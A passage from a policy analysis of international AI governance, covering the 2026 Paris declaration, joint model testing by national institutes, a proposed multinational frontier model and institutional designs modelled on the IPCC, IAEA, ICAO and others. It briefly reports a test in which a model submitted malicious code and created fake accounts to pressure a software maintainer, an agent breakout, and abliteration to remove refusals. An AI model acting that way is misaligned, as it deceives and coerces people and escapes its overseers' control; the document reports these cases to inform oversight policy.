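How much this requires depends on the verb, and the drafters chose their verbs carefully.

| Wording | Example | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Commit" | Developers will have ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use | Build and maintain the mechanism |
| "Agree" | Signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format | Publish, after deciding for themselves what is sensitive |
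| "Recognize" | Policy makers see a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Accept that the need exists |
| "Exploring" | Signatories see value in studying whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help | At most, study the question |

None of these verbs creates a duty under international law, and the declaration has no ratification procedure, deadline or body to hear complaints. "Commit" is still more useful than the others because an outsider could discover a breach, whereas it is hard to imagine how a government could break a promise to recognise a need. For example, if a developer lost control of a model during training and turned out to have no way of stopping it, people could see that it had broken its commitment without a court ruling.

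Even the firmer commitments have loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices, so a company that already lets in testers of its own choosing might not have to change anything. The shutdown commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. The developers only acknowledge that such models are at risk of abliteration, a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

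The promise of strict compliance has a similar gap. It refers to standards from "competent national authorities", and for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft the most important authority is the American government, which did not sign. Companies already have to obey binding rules in the countries where they operate, so the promise adds something only where an authority has recognised a voluntary standard.

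Official versions of the declaration also differ on whether they mention verification. The Dutch text and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) include it among the subjects on which participants wanted immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's version omits it. The difference has little practical effect, because none of the three commitments specifies who would do the verifying.

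According to Stanciuc, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit group in Paris, said that the declaration lacked force. Stanciuc also noted the absence of shared risk limits. CeSIA has wanted such limits for some time, and in a press release for a global call for red lines, it argued that only an international agreement could ensure the safe development of a technology that crosses borders (CeSIA, 2025).

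The text supports the criticism, because it sets no level of risk at which every developer must stop. Each company can go on setting its own, as under the Seoul commitments of 2024. Macron was more favourable, saying that everyone had made commitments on independent evaluation, alerts and responsibility, but those commitments do not answer the criticism about limits. A better defence is that governments cannot enforce a common limit until they can measure models in the same way, which the first commitment would give them a way to do. But the declaration sets no date for moving from measurement to limits.

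### Testing models together

Much of the measurement falls to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of national AI testing institutes. It began in November 2024 with AI safety institutes from the EU and nine countries, including the United States but not China. The institutes compare methods, run tests together and try to make their results comparable.

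In early 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint test of two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to get round the models' safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers. Human reviewers had to check the grading as a result. A Kenyan hospital therefore cannot assume that a model which passed tests in English will be equally safe in Kiswahili. Few governments could have learned this alone, because the work needed native speakers and testers in many countries.

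A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The institutes tested for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, but focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking models. These tests are useful groundwork, but they are not a system for approving models. In Paris the signatories recognised the role that NAAIMES could play but gave it no new money or powers.

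One member has shown how much a national institute can learn about a foreign model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute reported no resulting harm. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, the institute had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Britain needed access to the model to find the problem, but it did not need a treaty. The case also shows that a testing institute can create risks for outsiders if it does not seal off its tests.

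Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to share more of this knowledge. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do and practices on security, testing and evaluation. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies would help. The ministers also listed computing infrastructure, defence, research policy, international governance and the overlap between AI and fields such as biotechnology.

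The statement is weaker than that list suggests. The ministers only "committed to explore" these areas, subject to available resources, and stated that they were creating no rights or obligations. They gave no budget or dates. However, two allies can exchange a confidential test result much more easily than nine governments and nine companies can, and they don't need a treaty to do so. Like-minded countries often want to use AI against rivals as well as make it safer, as the defence plans illustrate, and this may discourage other countries from joining them.

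Britain also wants to bring international AI standards to the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). There it could present methods that a smaller group has already tried to the United States and China, which stayed out of the Paris Declaration. The presidency lets Britain set the agenda but not impose an outcome. A common way of describing test results has better prospects than the institution in the September Call, since it would not require either country to accept oversight.

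### Building a frontier model together

Some researchers want mid-sized economies to build their own frontier models. In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio and researchers from six European institutions, including CeSIA, published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which called for countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025).

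In early June 2026, Anthropic opened its cyber defence programme to European bodies such as the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO. Ten days later, the American order shut them out. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that a country such as Sweden can either adopt foreign models and accept that someone else may withdraw them, or limit its use of AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. They consider both choices bad and propose a third, a partnership of "AI bridge powers" that would start with a few countries sharing costs, access and the main decisions. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity, researchers and investors, and other members could contribute more computing power or specialised data.

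Members of a partnership could keep using a model they owned together, whatever Washington decided. They would also choose how to train and test it and how fast to proceed, which a customer cannot do. This second benefit explains the title *Access is Not Safety*, since European users who regained access to Mythos in July had no influence over the behaviour that the British testers found that month.

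The main difficulty is a lack of computing power. Europe has roughly a tenth as much AI computing power in operation as the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. Even if every country except the United States and China joined the partnership and contributed all its computing power, the partnership would have less than a seventh of the American total, based on the UN Scientific Panel's figures (10% ÷ 75% ≈ 0.13).

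That comparison slightly overstates the project's disadvantage. Several competing companies share the American total, and they use much of it to serve customers rather than to train new models. A partnership that used most of its machines to train one model could come closer to matching a single company's training run than to matching the whole country's capacity. It would then need more machines to run the model for hospitals and ministries.

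Its machines would also be in different countries. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after almost every step, which requires very fast connections inside one site. In distributed training, each data centre can do many steps before combining its results with the others'. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that these techniques have matured quickly since 2023, but nobody has demonstrated the newest ones at the scale of the largest models. The techniques let Europe pool its computing power but do not increase the total.

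The partnership would still have to buy chips from companies that American export controls can reach. This dependence is less dangerous in the short run than the one it would replace, because blocking chip exports delays the next data centre, whereas the June order switched off a model that was already running.

Whether the partnership would make AI safer is less certain. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that democratic governments might put trustworthiness ahead of short-term competition, but admit that a partnership would not favour safety by default. Members that had spent billions to catch up would feel pressure to release their model early, and the world would have one more frontier developer to monitor. In early December, eight European groups agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race", according to the headline of Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate*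 (2026). The partnership is supposed to avoid this kind of competition.

### Influence over models built elsewhere

Few countries will build a frontier model soon, so a coalition's influence depends mainly on what it can do about American and Chinese models. For example, if the nine Paris governments wanted independent testers to examine the next leading American model before its release, the developer could refuse.

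They could threaten to keep the model off their markets. Companies have a strong reason to cooperate when the market is large, but Finland, France and the Netherlands could not easily make this threat by themselves, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for all 27 EU members. The Commission signed the September Call but is not on the Paris list. A coalition that wants to use market access therefore needs the Commission's support more than a few additional signatories.

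The threat also gets weaker as people come to rely on a company's models. In the thirty-country case, a ban would hurt the hospitals as much as a foreign government's order to withdraw the models. Governments can more credibly threaten to refuse a new model than one in daily use, and having another model to switch to makes the threat more credible still. This is perhaps the best argument for a joint model, which would be useful in a negotiation even if it were weaker than the leading American models, as long as it could keep the hospitals running.

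Countries cannot use market access to directly control a model that its developer never sells. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to stop the breakout by OpenAI's agents in July. The Paris commitment on shutdown mechanisms covers training and internal use, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' assurances that the mechanisms work.

Skill in testing works differently, because companies can benefit from it. A good institute may find a dangerous fault before customers do, which gives a developer a reason to grant it access. But the developer can withdraw that access, and a government institute that depends on goodwill may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. A coalition needs no permission from the company or from Beijing to test a Chinese open model, so it may find one easier to examine than a closed American model. However, it could not recall the copies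 of an open model if it found something wrong.

Chip supply looks like the coalition's strongest lever. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply important equipment and materials. The Netherlands and Japan both signed in Paris. But cutting off supplies to American developers would hurt ASML's business and the coalition's access to new chips. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where they are sold. The Netherlands and Japan have already used much of their power over China by restricting exports. The accord that EconoTimes describes suggests that the United States is more likely to recruit chip suppliers against China than to face joint pressure from them.

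Purchasing is a milder tool and much easier to use. Health ministries could agree to buy only from developers that allow independent testing, publish the results and give notice before withdrawing a model. Google and Meta would have to accept these terms to win the contracts, even if they stayed away from Paris. Another American security order would probably override a notice clause, so ministries that need a model every day could also require a copy that runs on computers in their own country. Britain and Norway are already exploring secure hosting for public services. Companies may refuse to supply their best models on those terms because a copy abroad is easier to steal, but less capable models would be enough for uses such as hospital booking.

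## What kinds of international institution have been proposed?

The leaders who signed the September Call asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI, but said little about its design. Maas and Villalobos's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts 49 proposals by what the new body would do: build scientific or political agreement, coordinate regulation, enforce restrictions, keep order in an emergency, run joint research, or share out benefits. Most proposals use an older organisation as a model.

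Instead of creating a new body, governments could apply existing law to AI or give existing organisations more to do. Maas and Villalobos note that states increasingly prefer these options. They also warn that people who invoke organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much world politics has changed since.

The UN's Global Dialogue already works on political agreement. The table covers the other six jobs.

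| Job | Usual model | Societal risks it suits best | What it needs from states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Climate panel (IPCC) | Job loss, harm to public debate | Data, money, and independence for its experts |
| Inspect and restrict | Nuclear agency (IAEA) | Loss of control, severe misuse | Access to data centres and developers, and a response to breaches |
| Certify national regulators | Aviation agency (ICAO) | Dangers that spread from poorly regulated countries | Working regulators, and readiness to refuse trade |
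| Find shared weaknesses | Financial Stability Board | Dependence on a few suppliers, linked failures | Regular reports on who relies on whom |
| Run joint research | Physics laboratory (CERN) | Loss of control, concentration of power | Money, computing power and researchers for many years |
| Pay for access | Vaccine alliance (Gavi) | Unequal access | Donors |

### A scientific panel

Every five to seven years, hundreds of unpaid scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarize published climate research and state how confident they are in its findings. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then agree on the wording of the summary for policymakers line by line. This process is slow and can produce cautious wording, but a government can't easily dismiss a finding that its own delegates approved.

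In 2018, France and Canada suggested an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Later proposals added work that the IPCC does not do. For example, Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory with a standard database of incidents, a registry of crucial AI systems and an annual report. The registry would be the most useful part in the thirty-country case, because it could record which services share a model. The UN's Scientific Panel now does part of this work.

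A panel requires less of states than any other model. It suits gradual harms, since nobody can tell whether AI is reducing employment or distorting public debate without years of comparable data, but it is much less useful against sudden dangers.

An AI panel modelled on the IPCC would have less access to evidence, because companies hold much of the data on how people use AI, whereas anyone with the right instruments can measure the air. Bak-Coleman and others, whose proposal Maas and Villalobos review, expect restricted data to make such a panel's research far harder than the IPCC's. Roberts, another critic of the climate comparison, points out that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and that scientists agree less about some AI risks than about the climate. The panel would also have to report more often than the IPCC, because a six-year-old report on AI would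 describe models that hardly anyone still used.

### An inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not secretly turning nuclear material into weapons. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises not to acquire them and tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit, compare the records with their own measurements, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing.

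If inspectors find a serious breach, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or do nothing. The inspectors themselves cannot close a reactor or arrest anyone. Countries accept inspections partly because the treaty also promises them help with peaceful nuclear technology.

The best-known proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers released a system, and set security requirements. Companies could adopt some of these rules voluntarily first, and individual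 countries could then impose them.

OpenAI also proposed limits on the agency's role. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and each country would decide what an AI may say. The agency would concentrate on risks to human existence, so it would not help the hospitals in the thirty countries.

Other proposals go further. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an agency that would have to approve large training runs before developers could start them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI applications. Nindler's proposed enforcement agency could, in extreme cases, rely on force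 authorised by the UN Security Council.

All of these designs suit loss of control and severe misuse, where one country's caution is least likely to be enough. They also demand the most from states, which would have to let outsiders into their most secretive companies and agree in advance on how to respond to a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency gained its present powers gradually. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997.

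#### Is AI too different from nuclear material?

Bomb-grade uranium is scarce, hard to make and radioactive, whereas a trained AI model is a set of files that a thief can copy, and the chips used to train it have thousands of harmless uses. States built the first nuclear programmes, but private companies lead in AI. Kaushik and Korda compare indiscriminate AI regulation to regulating "the concept of nuclear fission itself". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) adds that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

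An agency could monitor the equipment used to build AI without trying to control the underlying knowledge. Nuclear inspectors do this when they monitor the enrichment plants and reactors where a weapons programme would get its material, without trying to control knowledge of physics. A frontier model also needs special equipment. It takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. OpenAI relied on the same idea in 2023 when it suggested tracking computing power and energy use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, found "workable approaches" to checking AI agreements even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The report's outlook was much less hopeful for detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

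This reply works for creating an advanced model but not for running one, which takes far less computing power, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Once somebody has stolen or published a model's files, inspectors at the original data centre can't prevent its use elsewhere. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a given model needs, so the agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and monitoring more sites.

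Some critics, including Stewart, prefer the nuclear agency's advisory missions to its inspections. In these missions, outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. A similar mission for AI could check whether a government can prevent the theft of AI models. It would find fewer deliberate breaches than an inspectorate, but a government could accept it without opening every laboratory.

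### What OpenAI and Anthropic now support

OpenAI's later statements about an international body are vaguer than its 2023 proposal. In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and that the body should respond quickly to changing circumstances (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*). The coordination he described could involve much less than inspection.

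Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in early June. It was concerned that AI systems might soon design their own successors, leaving people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and each could verify that the others had stopped. It promised research on how to make this possible.

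Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but did not propose any. It also did not ask for a watchdog in the policy section.

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), dated 8 June, says there should "ultimately be an international organization" to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. It says the organization should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not mention inspections, audits or licences, or say which countries would belong. Five days earlier, OpenAI had published a more detailed plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), but that was for American institutions.

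The headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* therefore credited Anthropic with a request it had not made. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* more accurately attributed the proposal for an international body to Altman and the option of a pause to Anthropic. The two ideas need different institutions. Developers could verify a single pause without a permanent agency, and such an agency could inspect developers for years even if it had no power to order a pause.

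Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wrote a policy essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* credits him with accepting that governments should be able to restrict dangerous systems, but criticises the international part of the essay for stopping at a group of democracies. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verification instead. Amodei's requests to the Security Council in September partly met this criticism, as they included ways for countries to verify one another's promises.

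In September, OpenAI was again more specific about domestic policy than international policy. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, supported compatible international standards for measuring capabilities and for deciding when development should slow or stop, but he directed his specific requests to Congress and American states. Neither company has since publicly described an international agency in as much detail as OpenAI did in 2023.

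Semafor reported that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had each said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. An international body could solve this problem. But Howard, another critic in Maas and Villalobos, warns that central control over frontier AI would favour already powerful laboratories. OpenAI's exemption for smaller developers only partly addresses this concern, because a start-up would lose the exemption once it grew past the threshold.

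### Certifying regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum safety standards for flying. It audits governments rather than airlines, checking whether each country has proper aviation laws and officials who can enforce them, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it decides that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the EU have similar policies.

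ICAO also helps countries improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site until they had resolved a significant safety concern.

Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organization to do the same for civilian AI, which they define as everything except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Their plan has four steps:

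1. *Agree on standards.* The organisation and national regulators would write minimum rules. In one version, countries would license any frontier model that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to train (a tenth of the EU's figure for presuming high-impact capabilities), the company that trains it, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed projects.
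2. *Certify countries.* The organisation would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Companies would still answer to their own governments.
3. *Limit trade.* Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.
4. *Make the limits automatic.* A country might need to have these trade limits in its own law before it could be certified.

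The fourth step, which is optional, would make punishment the default, so a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing it. This would help because governments usually dislike punishing a trading partner and hope that another government will do it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that one large market could leave and lead others to follow.

A hypothetical small country, Valmora, has two large data centres and a company that sells appointment software to hospitals abroad. Valmora passes a licensing law and hires inspectors. The organisation certifies the country, so the data centres can buy advanced chips and the software company can sell in every certified market.

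Three years later, one data centre rents 4,000 chips to an unlicensed developer, which trains a model above the limit. Valmora's regulator finds out, but ministers want the investment and impose no penalty. At the next audit, assessors find that Valmora has a good law but doesn't enforce it, and Valmora loses its certificate. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, already makes this kind of judgement by grading countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws.

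Each certified country then applies its own trade law. Chip makers cancel their deliveries. The software company, which had nothing to do with the illegal model, can no longer sell to foreign hospitals and complains to ministers every day. Valmora fines the data centre and asks the organisation to monitor its AI companies directly, a service the plan offers to countries without enough experts. After another audit, Valmora regains its certificate and its access to foreign markets.

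Valmora's story shows why the threat could work, but also how it would harm customers. The foreign hospitals have lost their appointment software, much as Anthropic's customers lost two models in June. A sensible version of the plan would let existing customers keep a product for a while, unless it was dangerous.

This model suits risks that spread from countries with weak rules, including misuse and loss of control. It would do little about job loss, because even a perfectly regulated AI system can replace call centre workers. Its main advantage for the United States and China is that their own officials would inspect their companies. Foreign inspectors would not see how a leading AI system worked, although some secrets could leak while experts were writing the standards.

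The aviation comparison fails for border checks, because officials can see which airline a landing aircraft belongs to but cannot tell from a car part whether its designer used a certified AI model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

The major powers broadly agree on aviation safety, but not on AI. If the organisation gave the United States or China a failing grade, few countries could realistically ban products that contained that country's AI. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for advanced nuclear ones. That would help keep the United States and China in the organisation, but would probably make it even less likely to give either of them a failing grade.

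### A stability board

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board after the banking crisis of 2008. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about 25 economies, as well as international financial bodies. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members tell one another about weaknesses in the financial system, agree on standards and review how well each has applied them. Every year the board lists about 30 banks whose failure could damage the whole system. National regulators require those banks to hold more capital and to plan how they could fail without bringing down others.

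This is the closest model for the thirty-country case. An AI board could list the AI models and cloud services on which too many public institutions rely. National regulators could then require the listed suppliers to observe notice periods and help customers move elsewhere. Listing would depend on how many institutions rely on a model rather than how capable it is, so a model could stay on the list long after better ones appeared.

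Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board is the best-known proposal of this kind, though its tasks are broader. It would coordinate national regulators and stop companies from escaping strict rules by moving to another country. It might also govern open-source AI and block people from uploading highly dangerous models, a power with no equivalent at the Financial Stability Board.

A stability board could be easier for the United States to accept because it would not be based on a treaty. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that the United States may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global structures for AI. But the board would depend on members reporting honestly about their suppliers, and some would keep the most sensitive connections secret.

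Finance also differs from AI in how quickly help can arrive. In a panic, a central bank can lend to a sound bank within hours, but a hospital can get a working replacement model that quickly only if engineers have already connected and tested it. A stability board also could not have stopped the June order.

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954, when twelve European countries pooled their money to build machines that none could easily afford alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

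People who call for a "CERN for AI" disagree about how open it should be. Slusallek, a German computer scientist, wants data and knowledge to flow freely among the partners. LAION, an open-source AI group, asked for a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Miotti instead proposes a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would share discoveries only after showing that they were safe, and a global moratorium would stop everyone else from building models above a set size.

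An open laboratory could reduce the concentration of power by giving universities and smaller countries something to build on, but it could also spread dangerous capabilities. Miotti's laboratory would address loss of control by ending the race between developers, but whoever ran it would have more power than any AI company has now. The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and others would partly avoid this trade-off by concentrating on making AI safer. It would still need access to companies' models, which could leak, and it might draw safety researchers away from those companies.

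The comparison with CERN fails partly because no company was racing it to discover the Higgs boson, and nobody could steal that discovery and use it to attack a power grid. The costs also differ, since CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year and the largest cloud companies together invest hundreds of times as much. A budget like CERN's could pay for a lot of safety research, but it could not keep a public laboratory at the frontier of AI for long.

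### A fund for access, or a reserve

Gavi, the vaccine alliance, uses money from governments and foundations to pay for vaccines in poorer countries, which contribute more as their incomes rise. A similar AI fund could pay for computing time, training and trusted evaluations. Ho and others propose a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or develop advanced systems and share them with its members, partly to encourage countries to accept common rules.

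Stafford and Trager explain why such a bargain might work with what they call the "Hopeless Laggard effect". A country far behind the leader has little chance of catching up, so it may prefer a guaranteed share of the technology to an expensive race. The leader benefits by having one less competitor. The effect should be stronger for a country with no frontier developer than for China, which has good reason to think it can compete.

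The comparison with vaccines understates the risks of providing access to AI. A powerful model can help an attacker as well as a doctor, while a vaccine dose protects its recipient and is of little use as a weapon. A supplier can also cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, whereas a donor can't take back a vaccination. A fund that only bought subscriptions would therefore widen access while making recipients more dependent on suppliers.

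The International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank is a better precedent for countries worried about being cut off from AI services. It stores low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that can't buy reactor fuel commercially and have complied with their safeguards agreements. Countries pay for the fuel they receive, so the bank is insurance rather than aid. An AI reserve could consist of a few regional data centres with open models ready to handle hospital bookings and benefit payments. It would need more upkeep than a uranium reserve, because models go out of date and hospital staff would have to practise switching to them.

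### One platform at the United Nations

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* combines many of these functions. The report, from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, is dated November 2025 and appeared as a research paper in November 2026. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese research institutes, and from several other countries.

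One proposal is for a global AI platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It would borrow scientific assessment from the IPCC, common standards from ICAO, peer review from the Convention on Nuclear Safety and emergency procedures from the World Health Organization. An appendix to the proposal matches 25 problems with possible remedies. For extreme emergencies, for example, the remedy is a set of internationally agreed procedures for suspending a risky experiment, halting a model's deployment or freezing money.

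The World Internet Conference report covers more of the slower risks than most proposals do. It discusses market concentration, dependence on technology and changes in employment, and it recommends an AI development fund and shared management of chips and computing power. However, none of the 25 entries in the appendix deals directly with job losses.

The World Internet Conference report differs from the certification plan on enforcement, although Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on both. Under the certification plan, Trager and colleagues would use import bans and chip controls against countries that failed certification. The World Internet Conference report criticises export controls and rules made by "small cliques", and would instead assess each country's compliance and link the result to its international reputation. That might influence Valmora, which needs foreign customers. A poor assessment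 would probably not change American policy, since the United States voted against even the appointment of the UN's scientific experts.

Combining all these functions on one platform could also weaken its scientific work. The IPCC can report unwelcome findings partly because it doesn't punish anyone for them. If the same platform assessed risks and judged compliance, governments would have a much stronger reason to influence the experts. The International Atomic Energy Agency separates some of these roles by leaving sanctions to the UN Security Council.

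The platform would have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", but the report does not say whether that includes entering a frontier laboratory. Member states would take on duties gradually through international conventions, so the platform could open before the major powers had agreed on the hardest questions. The nuclear agency also started with limited powers and took forty years to get the stronger ones.

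## What legal form could a framework take, and why would states comply?

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thought it too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He instead wanted shared rules, which he compared to traffic lights. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

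Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that, at a discussion in New York, Balakrishnan gave the agreements on the law of the sea and on climate change as examples. The law of the sea treaty tried to settle a whole subject at once, in 320 articles, while the climate convention settled very little and left the targets to later agreements. Governments could also ban a few dangerous acts one at a time, or do without a central treaty.

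| Form | How states negotiate it | How they change it | How they enforce it | How long comparable agreements took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive treaty | One package for the whole subject | Amendments, which usually bind only the states that ratify them | Courts or inspectors, if states agree to them | Law of the sea: nine years of talks, then twelve to take effect |
| Framework convention with protocols | Aims and bodies first, detailed duties later | New protocols, and decisions at regular meetings | Mostly national reports at first | Climate: about 15 months of talks, two years to take effect, eleven more until the first protocol did |
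| Narrow ban | One forbidden act | A new agreement, or updates to a technical annex | Anything from nothing to intrusive inspection | Partial nuclear test ban: under two weeks of final talks, two months to take effect. Biological weapons ban: three years from signature to taking effect |
| Regime complex | Separate texts in different groups | Each group revises its own | Each group uses its own means | G7 code for AI developers: about five months |

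### Settling everything in one treaty

A comprehensive treaty lets countries trade concessions across subjects. At the law of the sea conference (1973 to 1982), coastal states gained control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, while naval powers kept the right to sail through straits. In an AI treaty, countries with frontier developers might accept audits and notice periods, and other countries might police misuse in return for access to models.

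But when the parts of a treaty are negotiated as a package, a dispute over one can hold up all of them. The sea treaty required mining companies to share seabed technology with poorer countries, and most rich states stayed out until a 1994 agreement dropped that duty. The United States has never joined. If negotiations on an AI treaty began now and followed the sea treaty's timetable, the text would be ready in 2035 and take effect in 2047.

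A comprehensive treaty faces political obstacles as well as a long timetable. The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting support it. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The UN Secretary-General wants safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), published on 24 November, and no comprehensive treaty could meet that deadline.

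### Agreeing on the outline first

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, makes the fullest case for a framework convention. The convention's broad duties are vague but binding from the start. Protocols then make them specific, and each state chooses which protocols to ratify.

In the thirty-country case, the convention might require each state to "take appropriate measures" to keep essential services running if an AI supplier withdraws. A protocol agreed three years later might require suppliers to give hospitals and benefits agencies 90 days' notice, with a narrow exception for security emergencies. A government could join the convention without joining the protocol.

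Villalobos and Maas worry that without a common treaty, AI law will split into two systems. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with limits loose enough to protect their lead, while China and countries in the global South agree on sharing benefits. A treaty with vague duties on both subjects might keep all these states in one system until they are ready to agree on details. Events in 2026 make this worry look reasonable, since China's new AI organisation has no Western members and Pax Silica brings together partners of the United States.

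They also argue that delay can be useful. Governments don't yet know which AI rules will work, and multilateral treaties are so hard to amend that a bad one could last for decades. A convention would let governments write the details when they know more.

This vagueness is also a framework's main weakness. Some governments treat a minimum duty as all they need to do, and others ratify the convention but never the protocols. Nele Matz-Lück, a legal scholar cited by Villalobos and Maas, points out that states usually resort to a framework because they are deadlocked, so the protocols will probably be hard to negotiate too. Meanwhile, the public may believe that somebody is regulating AI.

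One proposal is a hybrid treaty that combines a detailed convention with later protocols. Where states already agree, the convention itself would set out specific duties and a way to check that states meet them. Similarly, the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste set specific rules on moving waste across borders and left liability for a later protocol. An AI convention would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and give members economic reasons to comply.

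This design is better than a purely vague convention, but it works only if states agree on enough to fill the detailed part. Villalobos and Maas point to the General Assembly's resolutions on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as signs of agreement. The Carnegie Endowment had already warned that shared adjectives like these hide differences between national rules. One prohibition the hybrid might include, on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning, would now be hard to apply without also covering the AI agents that companies sell. Even if a deadline makes governments negotiate a protocol, they may not agree on one.

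#### A protocol on AI safety
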